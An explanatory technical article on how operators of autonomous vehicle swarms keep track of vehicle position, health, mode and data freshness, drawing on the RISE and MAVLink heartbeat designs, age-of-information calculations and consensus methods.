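# Shared situational awareness and mode transparency between human operators and swarms of autonomous vehicles

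## What a swarm operator has to know

A swarm of autonomous vehicles is a group of drones, ground robots or boats that coordinate with one another and receive commands as a group. One operator can now direct dozens of vehicles, sometimes hundreds, often without being able to see them. Nearly everything the operator knows about the vehicles comes from a screen, which can show only what they have sent over a radio network. Researchers in human-swarm interaction, a branch of human factors engineering, study what the operator needs to know, how that information reaches the operator, and what happens when it arrives late or not at all.

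Flying even one drone takes a person's full attention. Airbus (2026), describing a demonstration in which several drones flew as a team, says that each aircraft ordinarily has a dedicated operator who steers it, operates the payload (such as a camera) and watches the flight screen. Thales' *AI-Driven Swarm Control* adds that each drone also occupies a radio link throughout its flight, so pilots and radio spectrum both limit how many drones can fly at once. Both companies sell a solution to this problem, but their description of it is reasonable.

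The pilot of a single drone pushes a stick, sees the camera picture tilt a moment later, and corrects the tilt if it is wrong. A swarm operator instead gives the whole group a command such as "scan this area", which engineers call a tactic, and software divides it into tasks for individual vehicles. The vehicles carry out their tasks and send back reports, which the operator has to use to judge whether the swarm is doing what the operator intended.

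Suppose an operator sends twelve drones to search a field, and on the map eleven symbols move off while one stays put. The twelfth drone may have a dead motor, or it may be waiting its turn to take off. The software may have kept it back to relay radio messages for the others, or it may be flying normally with a broken transmitter. A pilot with a control stick would find out by pushing it, but the swarm operator finds out only if the system reports the cause and the display shows it.

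### What counts as a swarm

There is no settled definition of a swarm. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, acknowledged this and provisionally defined a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. This coordination distinguishes a swarm from other systems that look like one from the ground.

When a swarm loses a vehicle in the middle of a search, the others can divide up the ground it would have covered. A drone light show is usually not a swarm, because software computes a separate timed path for every drone before the show. If a gust pushes one out of place, its neighbours carry on as planned. A fleet of independent vehicles is not a swarm either. Twenty delivery drones may share an owner and a control room, but each has its own parcel and destination, so losing one does not change the others'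 jobs.

In practice people use the word for all three. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes swarm technology as coordinating at least three and up to thousands of drones. Yet the summary page, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), gives aerial light shows as an example of what swarms can currently do. GAO also ranks swarms by sophistication. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, human operators control the vehicles individually at the lowest level. The British Army applied the term to a demonstration on Salisbury Plain in which one soldier controlled several small drones, each able to do a separate task. RUSI, a British defence think tank, defines a swarm as the collection of software and hardware that lets one operator control several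 platforms, which makes the ratio of people to machines the defining feature.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, may define "swarm" too strictly. It objects that companies sell "swarm robots" for warehouses in which one central computer coordinates everything, whereas a true swarm's behaviour emerges from the actions of separate robots. The distinction is valid in engineering, but operators need to know whether the division of work can change without their order more than they need to know where the computing happens. Someone running a light show needs to know whether each drone is on its path and on time. A fleet supervisor can check vehicles one by one. A swarm operator has to follow both the vehicles and an allocation of tasks that software may have changed since the operator last looked at the screen.

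### Three levels of situation awareness

Human factors researchers call the knowledge an operator needs "situation awareness." The standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future.

- Perception: the operator sees that drone 7 is three kilometres out and that its battery reads 20 per cent.
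- Comprehension: the operator realises that, against today's headwind, 20 per cent will not bring drone 7 home.
- Projection: the operator foresees that drone 7 will come down short of the landing site in a few minutes, and that another drone will have to leave its own sector to finish the search.

A display can support one level of situational awareness and neglect the next. For example, a column of battery percentages shows how much charge each drone has, but the operator still has to calculate how headwinds will affect the battery of every drone in the air.

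Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested how much these levels matter for a swarm. They gave 31 people a tablet and a simulated swarm of 20 robots searching for a single target. Hazards in the search area disabled any robot that entered them. In some runs the hazards were scattered at random, and in others they moved from place to place or spread like a fire. The experimenters occasionally paused the task to ask factual questions, a method called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They scored performance mainly by how close the centre of the surviving robots came to the target. Higher awareness went with better performance, and perception and projection mattered most.

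Situation awareness and performance do not always improve together. Participants did better from one attempt to the next while their measured awareness stayed about the same, so part of the improvement must have come from something else, presumably practice with the tablet. Wattearachchi and colleagues also mention an earlier study of pilots in a new fighter aircraft. The pilots had better situation awareness than before, but their missions were still mediocre at best, partly because they had not adapted their tactics to what they could now see. Knowing what the swarm is doing does not guarantee a good decision, but without that knowledge an operator can hardly make one except by luck, and will struggle afterwards to work out what failed.

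### Modes, mode errors and surprises

An operator has to know some things that even a person standing next to the vehicle can't see, such as its mode. A mode is a setting or state that determines how a vehicle or swarm responds to commands and events. Two drones hovering side by side may look identical, even though one will fly home if it loses radio contact and the other will stay in place until its battery runs out.

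A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. The classic example comes from the Airbus A320 airliner, where pilots set the descent with a knob that controls the angle in one mode and the vertical speed in the other. On early versions of the aircraft, the display read "-3.3" for a descent of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A pilot who meant to set a 3.3-degree descent but didn't notice that vertical-speed mode was active would instead set 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as intended (at approach speed, 3.3 degrees is roughly 800 feet per minute).

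Mode errors are a common cause of automation surprises, in which the automation does something the user did not expect. A surprise can also occur without any error in the operator's last action. For example, a drone may switch itself into return-home mode when its battery falls below a threshold and turn back halfway through a search, even though the operator did nothing and doesn't know why it turned back.

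A swarm control could be as ambiguous as the A320's knob. Dragging a marker across the map might move one drone in a mode where the marker belongs to the selected drone, but forty in a mode where it belongs to the search area. The gesture and the marker look the same in both modes, so the operator has to learn which one was active by watching what happens next, which works only if the drones' reports arrive promptly.

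### What "shared" adds

Endsley's levels describe one person's awareness. In a swarm, the vehicles also hold information, some of which exists nowhere else. Shared situation awareness means that the operator and the vehicles hold compatible information about the state of the swarm, the plan and the surroundings wherever their tasks depend on it. This information need not be identical, since the operator doesn't need the speed of every motor and a drone doesn't need the reason for the mission to fly its route. But if the operator believes a road is closed to the swarm, the onboard route planner should also have it marked as closed.

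The tablet experiment shows the arrangement in miniature. Each simulated robot could measure the strength of a signal from the target, which fell off with distance according to

β = P/d²

where P is the power of the source and d the robot's distance from it. A robot that halved its distance therefore measured a signal four times as strong, and the swarm used such measurements to home in. The robots had no information about the hazards. The operator did, from text messages on the tablet, and could pass it on by tapping squares of the map to mark them as places to avoid, or could swipe across the screen to push nearby robots in a given direction. So the robots held the clue to the target, the operator held the warnings, and neither could do the job well alone. If an operator read a warning and forgot to tap the square, the operator's own awareness was excellent and the shared awareness was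 not. A robot would drive into the fire all the same.

An operator can also mistake a drone's sensible action for an error. Suppose a drone detects an obstacle and flies around it. If the operator has received no report of the obstacle, the drone seems to be leaving its route for no reason, and the operator may well order it back.

### Swarm control in use and on trial

In 2020 UNIDIR wrote that military swarms were not yet operational and the technology was rather brittle. By late 2026 soldiers were using something close to a swarm for daily supply work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes a system that carries cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the designated point without GPS, which Russian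 electronic warfare units jam. The operator sees all the drones in a single interface and can switch between them with a click, taking manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

The 108th Separate Assault Battalion, the "Da Vinci Wolves", was among the first units to use the system routinely, and the ministry reports that the number of the battalion's cargo deliveries doubled within a month. This result covers only one battalion and comes from the ministry promoting the technology, with no figures for drones lost or for how many drones each operator handled. It is good evidence that the method works well enough for soldiers to rely on it, but it is little evidence of how well the operators followed what their drones were doing.

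For most of the flight, the operator supervises a group of drones. In the final minutes, close to the front, the operator clicks on one drone and becomes its pilot, while the rest continue on their own. The operator then needs to know at once which drone it is, how high it is flying and how much battery remains. The ministry's picture of the interface provides much of this information, showing the drones on their routes over a map, with altitude and voltage readings and a marker for the home point.

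Elsewhere the systems are mostly at the stage of trials and demonstrations:

- Thales, the French defence company, has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, software meant to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Thales wants the tactical leader to concentrate on designing the manoeuvre while the system manages the complexity.
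- The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says that it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, as Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports.
- Auterion, a drone software company, announced a 20-drone swarm at a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. A month later it demonstrated ten drones from three manufacturers in Munich, according to Janes.
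- The Pentagon planned an event called Crucible for the summer of 2026, at which, DefenseScoop (2026) reported, each swarm had to have at least four drones in the air at once and mix products from different vendors.

Such counts give the size of a demonstration, which is different from fan-out, an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can handle with acceptable performance.

The most ambitious programme is the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is meant to let one operator direct a mixed group of vehicles across several domains. The Pentagon's launch statement of 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offers up to $100 million in prizes. Companies compete in a series of sprints and drop out if they fail one. The software has to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into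 actions by the machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to command in plain language about effects, timing and priorities, without clicking through menus. He also wants the human always to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation covered whether operators could "task, manage and understand" the systems. The Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge ends.

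Donovan's two wishes conflict somewhat. A menu is tedious, but it shows which options exist and which one is active. A spoken sentence leaves more for the software to interpret, so the operator needs a clearer report of its interpretation.

### The questions an operator must be able to answer

Wattearachchi and colleagues identified six kinds of information that the operator needed in their search task: where the robots and the target were, how the robots were moving, how the search was progressing, where the hazards were, which robots were lost, and which were trapped. An operator of real vehicles with radios and several modes needs a somewhat different list, which can be put as five questions.

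1. Where is each vehicle? With a large swarm the operator may only need to know where the group is, until one vehicle strays.
2. Is it healthy? This covers the battery, motors, sensors and radio, and whether a fault matters for the task in hand.
3. What is it doing, and why? The answer includes the active mode and whatever put the vehicle into it, whether an order from the operator, a decision by the software or an event such as a low battery.
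4. What will it do next? The operator needs this for the current plan and also for likely disruptions, above all the loss of radio contact.
5. How old is the answer? Engineers call this the age of information: the time since the newest report to arrive was generated on the vehicle.

A swarm operator has to know how old the information on the display is. People who have only flown one drone at close range tend not to think about this, because they have a live picture. In a swarm, the question applies to everything the operator knows about the drones, and some designs deliberately make it more pressing. Thales' *SwarmMaster Droneteaming* advertises a non-permanent data link as protection for the operator, with the drones coordinating on board between contacts. During those gaps, the operator's information gets older. A drone flying at 15 metres per second whose last report is ten seconds old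 may be 150 metres from its symbol on the map, and unless the display shows the report's age, that symbol looks just like one updated a moment ago.

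## How each vehicle's state reaches the screen

Each vehicle in a swarm carries a computer that estimates the vehicle's position and condition from its sensor readings. The computer sends the estimate in a message over a radio network to the ground, where software updates a table of vehicles and uses it to draw an icon on the operator's map. Any of these steps can add a delay or an error, and the icon may look the same whether or not this happens.

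This section uses the Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem (RISE) as its example. The defence company Northrop Grumman built RISE for OFFSET, a swarm programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's design in detail, including the parts that failed and had to be removed. In November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, one operator used RISE to command 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Some of its components now have better replacements, but a report from a newer drone still has to pass through the same steps.

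### From sensor to icon

On a quadcopter at Fort Campbell, the flight controller, a small computer that keeps the aircraft stable, used readings from the GPS receiver, magnetometer, altimeter and accelerometer to estimate where the aircraft was and which way it was facing. Every later step in getting the aircraft's state to the operator's screen depends on this estimate, and none makes it more accurate.

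The quadcopter's main computer ran ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages under named topics. These programs monitored the vehicle's components, tracked its task, and combined this information with its position in a heartbeat, a short message the vehicle sends repeatedly to report that it is operating and what state it is in. Another program prepared the heartbeat for the radio by replacing the topic's name with a 32-bit number and packing the fields into a compact binary form.

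On the ground, software reversed these steps. It looked up the topic number in a list, discarded the message if the number wasn't there, and otherwise passed the contents to the control program. A heartbeat from a new sender added a row to the program's table of vehicles, so nobody had to register 174 vehicles by hand. The control stations also broadcast heartbeats, so the vehicles and other stations could detect which stations were online.

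The operator therefore sees the contents of a table. When a vehicle's heartbeats stop, the table holds only its last position, and the icon stays there until a rule changes it. In RISE, the program marked a vehicle "unknown" and changed its colour after seven seconds without a heartbeat. The label is accurate because missing heartbeats don't show whether the vehicle has crashed or is working normally behind a concrete wall.

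### What a heartbeat contains

RISE's heartbeat had fourteen fields. Taranta and colleagues list each field's name and data type, which make most of the meanings easy to guess. The table matches the fields to the operator's questions and compares them with the heartbeat of MAVLink, a message protocol that many drones and ground stations use.

| RISE heartbeat fields | What they help the operator answer | MAVLink heartbeat |
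|---|---|---|
| sender | Which vehicle is this? | system and component number |
| latitude, longitude, altitude, heading | Where is it? | none (separate messages) |
| battery, health | Is it healthy? | a general system status |
| active job, state, action, mission status | What is it doing? | two mode fields |
| configuration hash, fidelity level | What equipment does it have, and is it real or simulated? | vehicle type and autopilot |
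| uptime in seconds | Has it restarted? Indirectly, how old is this report? | none |

The fidelity level was included because RISE could mix real and simulated vehicles in one exercise. The configuration hash is a number computed from a vehicle's configuration, which makes it easy to compare two vehicles. The 64-bit health field can record the condition of many separate components. Northrop Grumman's team assigned component health to a swarm health engineer rather than the operator. The engineer also watched the network and could open a list of any vehicle's components.

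These fields show fairly well where a vehicle is and whether it is healthy. They also show what it is doing, and RISE could trace its current job back to the tactic that produced it, which partly explains why the vehicle is doing that job. But the heartbeat has no field for the cause of a change. If a drone abandons a search because its battery is low, the operator has to infer that the battery was the reason.

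The heartbeat also doesn't contain the vehicle's next step. In RISE, the control software had issued the tasks, so it could show the list of waypoints for some of them. The list is a good guide to the next step as long as the vehicle keeps to the plan.

The fields are least useful for judging a report's age, because none of the fourteen gives the time when the vehicle generated it. Under the seven-second rule, the ground station measures the time since the last heartbeat arrived, so it treats a heartbeat that spent five seconds in a queue as new. The ground station can use the uptime field to detect changes in this delay. If a vehicle's reported uptime has advanced by 60 seconds while the ground clock has advanced by 64, its reports have fallen four seconds further behind. A timestamp would be simpler, provided the vehicle and ground clocks agree.

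### MAVLink's heartbeat and its modes

MAVLink's heartbeat is much smaller. It contains the vehicle type, the autopilot, two mode fields, a system status and the protocol version. Position and battery level are sent in other messages, at their own rates. A ground station can therefore hold a heartbeat from half a second ago and a position from ten seconds ago for the same drone, so a "connected" indicator based on the heartbeat doesn't show whether the position is current.

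MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* sets no universal heartbeat rate or time limit for disconnection, because both depend on the radio channel. Typically, each component sends one heartbeat a second and treats another as disconnected after missing four or five of its heartbeats. Under the protocol, a component must not send heartbeats while faulted. In particular, developers should not send them from a separate thread that has no information about the rest of the component. Such a thread could keep reporting a healthy drone after the flight software had frozen, which would be worse for the operator than receiving no heartbeats.

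A component may also stop sending everything except heartbeats when it detects no other system on the channel. If the ground station's transmitter fails, the drone can therefore stop sending telemetry even though its own radio works.

The base mode field is a set of flags with broad meanings. MAVLink defines one flag for a vehicle that stabilises itself but needs steering, another for a vehicle flying to waypoints, and another for a vehicle that finds its own goals. The custom mode field is a number that identifies the precise flight mode, and its meaning depends on the autopilot. ArduPilot's *Get and Set FlightMode* warns that even within ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, the numbering varies by type of vehicle. For example, 4 means Guided on a copter, where the vehicle flies to points sent from the ground, but Hold on a rover, where the vehicle stops. In a mixed swarm, a ground station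 that looked up the number in the wrong list would show a plausible but incorrect mode.

In MAVLink's newer *Standard Modes Protocol*, the vehicle sends the ground station a list of its modes and their names. Common modes such as take-off, landing and holding position have the same identifier on every autopilot. Another message, nominally sent every two seconds, reports the current mode and the intended mode, which is the last one commanded.

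If the operator orders a drone to start its mission and the drone can't enter that mode, the heartbeat alone shows the drone in Hold, which might mean the order never arrived. The newer message shows Mission as the intended mode and Hold as the current one, so the operator can tell that the order arrived and failed. The two values also differ when a failsafe, an automatic response to a fault, takes a drone out of the commanded mode. The message doesn't include the reason, so a flat battery and a lost link can produce the same pair of values.

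The autopilot PX4 has offered the whole service since version 1.15. ArduPilot added part of it in version 4.7. It lists its modes and reports the current one, but does not identify which modes are standard. A ground-control program can also show the wrong label after receiving a correct message. *Standard Modes / External Flight Mode failures*, a help page for the widely used program QGroundControl, covers cases in which a mode is missing from the menu or appears under the wrong name. It warns that a recording of the radio traffic is not enough to diagnose these failures, since the recording doesn't show how the program processed the messages.

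### Getting hundreds of radios to share the air

Heartbeat messages are tiny. In RISE's version, the numbers take up 57 bytes, and the vehicle's name and job add a little text. Northrop Grumman still needed three attempts to send such messages reliably, because of the number of radios and the obstacles between them.

RISE first used ordinary Wi-Fi, in which every vehicle communicates through a fixed access point. Someone had to survey the site in advance, place the access points, and provide each with power and a connection, which is impractical in an enemy-held town. Even after careful surveys, the concrete buildings left large dead zones where vehicles could not reach any access point. CCAST, a rival OFFSET system, kept using access points and had a related problem. Two drones side by side could not exchange messages unless both were connected to the access point, which raised the risk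 of collision.

Northrop Grumman then bought radios that form a mesh, a network in which any vehicle can relay messages for the others, so a robot inside a building can reach the operator through a drone hovering outside. But RISE still used ROS 2's standard messaging, which runs on the Data Distribution Service (DDS), and on the mesh this failed beyond a few tens of vehicles. DDS generates a lot of traffic for discovery, the process by which programs find one another. All the radios shared the same frequencies, so when many transmitted at once they lost data, and the retransmissions crowded the channel further until the network was practically unusable. Engineers from the DDS supplier worked on the problem with the team but could not get hundreds of vehicles running.

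So the team wrote its own replacement using multicast, in which a sender transmits a message once to a group and every member receives it. If each of 174 vehicles sent one report a second to each of the others individually, the network would have to carry about 30,000 messages a second. With multicast, the vehicles send 174 messages a second, plus whatever relaying the mesh requires.

The team also divided messages into two classes. An unreliable message goes out once and is not resent if lost. For a reliable message, each receiver checks the sequence numbers and requests whatever is missing. The team set a two-second back-off before the first request, ten seconds between repeats and a maximum of three retries, so that poor reception would not set off a flood of repairs.

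Reliable delivery suits messages that matter however late they arrive, such as a report that a building contains a threat. It is a poor fit for positions, because by the time a lost position was resent and received, the vehicle would have moved and probably sent a newer one. Resending would only have taken airtime from fresh reports. Taranta and colleagues do not state whether the heartbeat used reliable or unreliable delivery, but unreliable delivery would have been the sensible choice.

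### What newer systems have changed

*The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zenoh, a messaging system designed for unreliable networks, gained top-level support in ROS 2 in 2025 as an alternative to DDS, which remains the default. The paper also warns that setting a deadline for a message in DDS only raises a signal when the message is late and does not make it arrive sooner.

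Lee and colleagues include a member of the Zenoh project, so independent tests are useful. In *Performance Comparison of ROS2 Middlewares for Multi-robot Mesh Networks in Planetary Exploration*, Chovet, Garcia and colleagues (2024) drove a small rover among buildings while it sent a message every half second across a real mesh to a fixed station. Over 105 two-minute runs, they compared Zenoh with two versions of DDS, Fast DDS and Cyclone DDS, at message sizes from 1 to 64 kilobytes. Zenoh's average delay was 76 per cent lower than that of Fast DDS and 70 per cent lower than that of Cyclone DDS. At its worst, Fast DDS delivered messages 50 seconds late. Zenoh's advantage was clearest for small messages, the kind used for heartbeats. But the network had only two rovers, the fixed station and a static antenna, so the experiment does not show how Zenoh behaves when dozens of radios compete for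 the channel, which is where RISE's DDS broke down.

Other developers are moving drones onto mobile phone networks. *ReDrone5G* (2026) describes a field trial that ran video, MAVLink telemetry and control commands together over a commercial 5G network and a private one. Earlier studies had tended to concentrate on one of these services. On the private network, video had one session, and telemetry and control shared another. This separation makes sense because small telemetry and control messages can end up queuing behind the much larger volume of video data. However, 5G brings back fixed base stations and, with them, possible dead zones.

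### How old the picture is

Even a well-designed network loses some reports and delays the rest, and both raise the age of information. *Age of Information Minimization in UAV-Enabled Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025) divides time into slots and updates the age with a rule that is easy to simulate. If a report gets through during a slot, the age drops to the time since that report was generated. Otherwise, the age goes up by one slot.

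Three quantities determine the average age of the displayed state. Suppose a vehicle sends a report every T seconds, each report that gets through takes D seconds to arrive, and the network loses each report independently with probability p. When a report arrives, the age is D. It then grows by one second every second until the next report arrives, K reporting intervals later. K is 1 if the next report gets through, and 3 if the next two are lost and the third gets through.

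During a gap of length KT the age rises steadily from D to D + KT, so its average over that gap is D + KT/2. A simple average over the gaps would be too optimistic, however, because a long gap takes up more of the clock than a short one. Weighting each gap by its length gives

average age = D + T × E[K²] / (2 × E[K])

where E means the expected value. With independent losses, K follows a geometric distribution, for which E[K] = 1/(1 − p) and E[K²] = (1 + p)/(1 − p)². Substituting these gives

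average age = D + T(1 + p) / (2(1 − p))

If a drone sends one report a second, each report takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and half of them are lost, the latest report received is on average 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 seconds old. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 25 metres in that time.

Under the same assumptions, a seven-second limit marks a healthy vehicle as "unknown" only if all seven reports due in that time are lost, which has probability p⁷, where p is the loss rate. At a loss rate of one half, that is 0.8 per cent, so on average between one and two of 174 healthy vehicles would wrongly appear as unknown at any moment.

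| Share of reports lost | Average age | Distance flown at 15 m/s | Healthy vehicles marked "unknown", out of 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 s | 10 m | 0 |
| 50% | 1.7 s | 25 m | 1 to 2 |
| 80% | 4.7 s | 70 m | 36 |
| 90% | 9.7 s | 145 m | 83 |

All these numbers are illustrative. Taranta and colleagues give no rate for RISE's heartbeat, and the loss rates are round figures chosen to show that the picture degrades slowly at first and then very fast.

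A shorter time limit detects failures sooner but causes more false alarms. With half the reports lost, a four-second limit would wrongly mark about eleven of the 174 vehicles at any moment. The seven-second limit avoids most of these errors, but a failed drone's icon can look normal for up to seven seconds, enough time for a healthy drone to fly 105 metres.

Sending reports more often gives the operator a more recent picture as long as the channel has room. In the example, doubling the rate reduces the average age from 1.7 seconds to 0.95. But if the extra traffic raised the loss rate from 50 to 80 per cent, the average age would increase to about 2.5 seconds.

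*WiSwarm* (2022) instead managed network traffic to keep data fresh, using software that runs on top of ordinary Wi-Fi equipment. The test task was to track moving objects using data from several drones. In flight, plain Wi-Fi supported at most two drones and the new software at least five. With fourteen small computers standing in for drones on the ground, the software improved data freshness by a factor of 109 and cut the tracking error to about a quarter. The smaller gain in tracking suggests that fresher data helps only until something else limits the task.

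The formula also treats the delay D as fixed, but in practice it can grow as reports queue. Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *FlyBlind*, found that a simulated drone's displayed state could be about 12 seconds old and about 46 metres off while the link indicators looked healthy. A ground station can detect this only by checking the age of the reports.

Much of the recent work on drones and age of information concerns the freshness of the data the drones collect rather than of their own reported state. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulates four drones gathering readings from clusters of ground sensors and removes one drone halfway through. The other three take over its clusters because the scheduler raises the priority of any cluster that has had too few visits. An operator watching such a swarm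 would need two ages for each drone, one for its sensor readings and one for its position, since either may be stale while the other is fresh.

Age is also an imperfect measure of error. An old position is still correct for a parked rover but badly wrong for a fast drone. *Age of Gossip With Cellular Drone Mobility* (2026) lists several alternatives, including the age of incorrect information, and uses version age, which is the number of versions a receiver is behind the source. Version age would suit a mission plan, since an hour-old plan is still current if nobody has changed it. For a moving vehicle, age in seconds multiplied by speed gives a decent first estimate of the position error.

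### Why losses come in bursts

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each report is lost independently. When a drone flies behind a building, it loses every report until it comes out again. A crowded channel stays crowded for a while, and a mesh network needs time to find new routes after its topology changes.

The rover experiment shows the last of these. As the rover drove round the buildings, the mesh changed from a square, with several routes to the station, to a line with only one. Chovet and colleagues found that the outages clustered between 60 and 90 seconds into the run, while the network was reorganising, and that the connection was mostly good before and after.

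Engineers often represent such a link with the Gilbert-Elliott model, in which the link switches between a good state and a bad one and tends to stay in each for some time. *Age of Information with Gilbert-Elliot Servers and Samplers* (2020) calculates the average age under this kind of switching. In a simpler example, the link delivers 20 reports in a row at one a second, loses the next 20, and repeats the cycle. Half the reports are lost, as before, but the average age is about 6 seconds instead of 1.7, and the seven-second rule marks the healthy vehicle as unknown about 35 per cent of the time instead of 0.8 per cent. An operator or buyer therefore learns little from an average loss rate without also knowing how long the outages last.

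Bursts also tend to affect several vehicles together. Four robots searching the same basement may all depend on one relay at the door, and if it fails, the operator loses contact with all four at once. The operator is therefore likely to see no icons marked unknown for several minutes and then a whole cluster, rather than one or two scattered ones. A cluster in one place suggests a fault in the radio path more than four simultaneous breakdowns, but it also leaves the operator without current information about a whole part of the mission.

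### Reports that arrive on time and are wrong

The network cannot correct a vehicle's wrong estimate of its own position, and the obvious cause of such an error is GPS interference. Jamming overwhelms the satellite signals, so the flight controller may have to estimate the position from its other sensors, with an error that grows over time. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones and can make the receiver compute a completely different position. In both cases, the heartbeat can arrive on time and with a low age of information but contain the wrong latitude and longitude.

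RISE had problems at Fort Campbell even without any reported interference. Errors in localisation and sensing kept the ground vehicles from moving precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase of the exercise. Taranta and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to individual vehicles that could not accurately locate themselves and navigate.

RISE's heartbeat had no field for position uncertainty. It stored latitude as a 64-bit number, which is precise enough to separate points far less than a millimetre apart. The operator's map would show a crisp icon whether the position estimate was accurate to one metre or to thirty.

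A wrong position can also disrupt collision avoidance and job assignment. RISE's vehicles could use one another's reported positions to avoid collisions, and each vehicle's bid for a job depended partly on its distance from the job. A drone whose position was wrong by two streets could win a job that suited another drone better, and its neighbours would steer around the wrong spot.

The best protection is a second source of position that does not share the fault. RISE's ground vehicles could operate without GPS because they had wheel encoders, which measure how far the wheels have turned, and a lidar, which measures distances to surrounding objects with a laser. The drones did not have that combination. When two sources disagree, the vehicle can report the disagreement, and the display can draw the position as a circle whose size reflects the uncertainty. This works well against jamming,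 which makes the estimate visibly worse. Careful spoofing is harder to detect, because a receiver that accepts the counterfeit signals may report the wrong position with low uncertainty, which the display would draw as a small circle.

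## Keeping vehicles and operators on the same information

Vehicles with accurate sensors and working radios can still hold different information, because each has detected different things and received different messages. Operators at separate screens can have the same problem. To act as a group, vehicles and operators need to combine their reports into one account, and someone has to notice when a member is missing part of it.

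In a centralized design, every vehicle reports to one control station, which merges the reports and sends out the result. In a distributed design, vehicles exchange reports with whichever neighbours they can reach, and each builds its own account of the situation. Real systems often mix the two. RISE, Northrop Grumman's 174-vehicle system, assigned tasks centrally, but its vehicles also received one another's sightings and stored them on board.

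### Agreeing on a number

The basic distributed method is average consensus. Each vehicle starts with its own estimate of some quantity and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' estimates:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × Σ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is vehicle i's estimate, the sum runs over every neighbour j whose messages it receives, and ε is a small step size. In a connected network with two-way links, the estimates converge on their average if ε is less than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any vehicle has.

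Suppose four vehicles initially estimate a casualty's distance along a street as 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. They form a chain in which each receives estimates only from the vehicles next to it, and ε is one quarter. The table compares this chain with the same vehicles after the middle link fails.

| Round | Connected chain | Split into two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| start | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20 and 30, 40 |
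| 1 | 12.5, 20, 30, 37.5 | 12.5, 17.5 and 32.5, 37.5 |
| 4 | 17.3, 21.8, 28.2, 32.7 | 14.7, 15.3 and 34.7, 35.3 |
| eventually | all 25 | both 15 and both 35 |

Whenever two neighbours move their values closer together, one value rises by as much as the other falls, so the total stays at 100 and the only value all four can share is 25. After the split, each pair keeps its own total and settles on its own average. The members of each pair then agree with each other, but the two pairs' values differ by 20 metres.

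The pairs also agree sooner. After four rounds, the estimates within each pair differ by about 0.6 metres, while those at the ends of the connected chain still differ by 15 metres. The chain needs 17 rounds to bring every vehicle's estimate within 1 metre of 25 metres. An operator who judged the swarm by how closely its vehicles agreed would prefer the broken network. A display can prevent this mistake by showing how many vehicles contributed to the estimate, for example "15 m, from 2 of 4 vehicles".

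Agreement among all four doesn't make the estimate right either. If the casualty is at 38 metres, the fourth vehicle began with an error of 2 metres and ended with an error of 13 after consensus. Averaging works well when the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. It doesn't reduce an error that all the vehicles share, such as a spoofed GPS signal that shifts every position by 50 metres. If there are two casualties, at 10 and 40 metres, the average falls on an empty stretch of road. So the software has to decide whether the reports concern the same person before it averages them.

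If the middle link recovers, the pairs resume the exchange and reach 25. But if the first vehicle crashes during the split, the remaining vehicles, with estimates of 15, 35 and 35, settle on about 28. Lost messages also shift the result. If the second vehicle misses the first one's message in the opening round, it moves to 22.5 instead of staying at 20, and the group ends up at 25.6. One such error is trivial, but many can add up, and the vehicles will still agree just as closely on the wrong number.

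### Counting the same sighting twice

Two independent sightings of a person should make the swarm more confident that someone is there, but two copies of the same sighting should not. A mesh network routinely produces such copies because messages travel by several routes.

Suppose drone A's camera detects a person in a doorway, and that a detection is four times as likely when someone is there as when nobody is. If the chance that someone was there was even beforehand, it is now 80 per cent. A sends the detection to B and C, and both relay it to D. If D treats the two messages as separate sightings, it applies the factor of four twice, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A third relayed message would raise this to 98 per cent, though no camera has recorded the doorway again.

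The simple remedy is to label each observation with the vehicle that made it and a serial number, so that D can discard the second copy. RISE's detection messages stated which vehicle had seen an object, what the object was and where it was, which is much of the information such a label needs.

Labels stop working when B merges A's sighting with its own before passing on the result, because D can no longer separate A's share. Engineers then combine estimates more cautiously, using methods such as covariance intersection, which avoids understating the error however much information the two estimates share. Suppose D receives two position estimates, each with a typical error of 10 metres. If they were independent, combining them would cut the error to about 7 metres. Covariance intersection leaves it at 10 even when they are independent, which wastes some information. For an operator, a circle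 of uncertainty that is somewhat too large is usually better than one that is too small, because a circle that is too small discourages a second look.

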